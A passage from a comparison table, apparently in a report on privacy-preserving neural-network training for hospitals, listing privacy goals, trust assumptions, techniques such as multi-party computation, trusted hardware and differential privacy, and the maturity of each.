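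| The hospitals must not see one another's records or the weights | A regulator that trusts none of them | Multi-party computation with a collaborative proof | Separate parts only; apparently no proof of neural-network training |
| The hospitals must not see one another's records or the weights | A regulator that trusts enough of the training machines | Multi-party computation with Arc's signed receipts | Prototype tested with up to 85 million weights |
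| The hospitals must not see one another's records | A regulator that trusts the chip maker | Federated learning on trusted hardware, as Guo and colleagues propose | Prototype; depends on the hardware withstanding attacks |
| Users of the finished network must not learn about individual patients | The patients and the regulator | Any of the above, plus differential privacy and a proof of the noise | Prototypes with a single trainer and up to 11 million weights |
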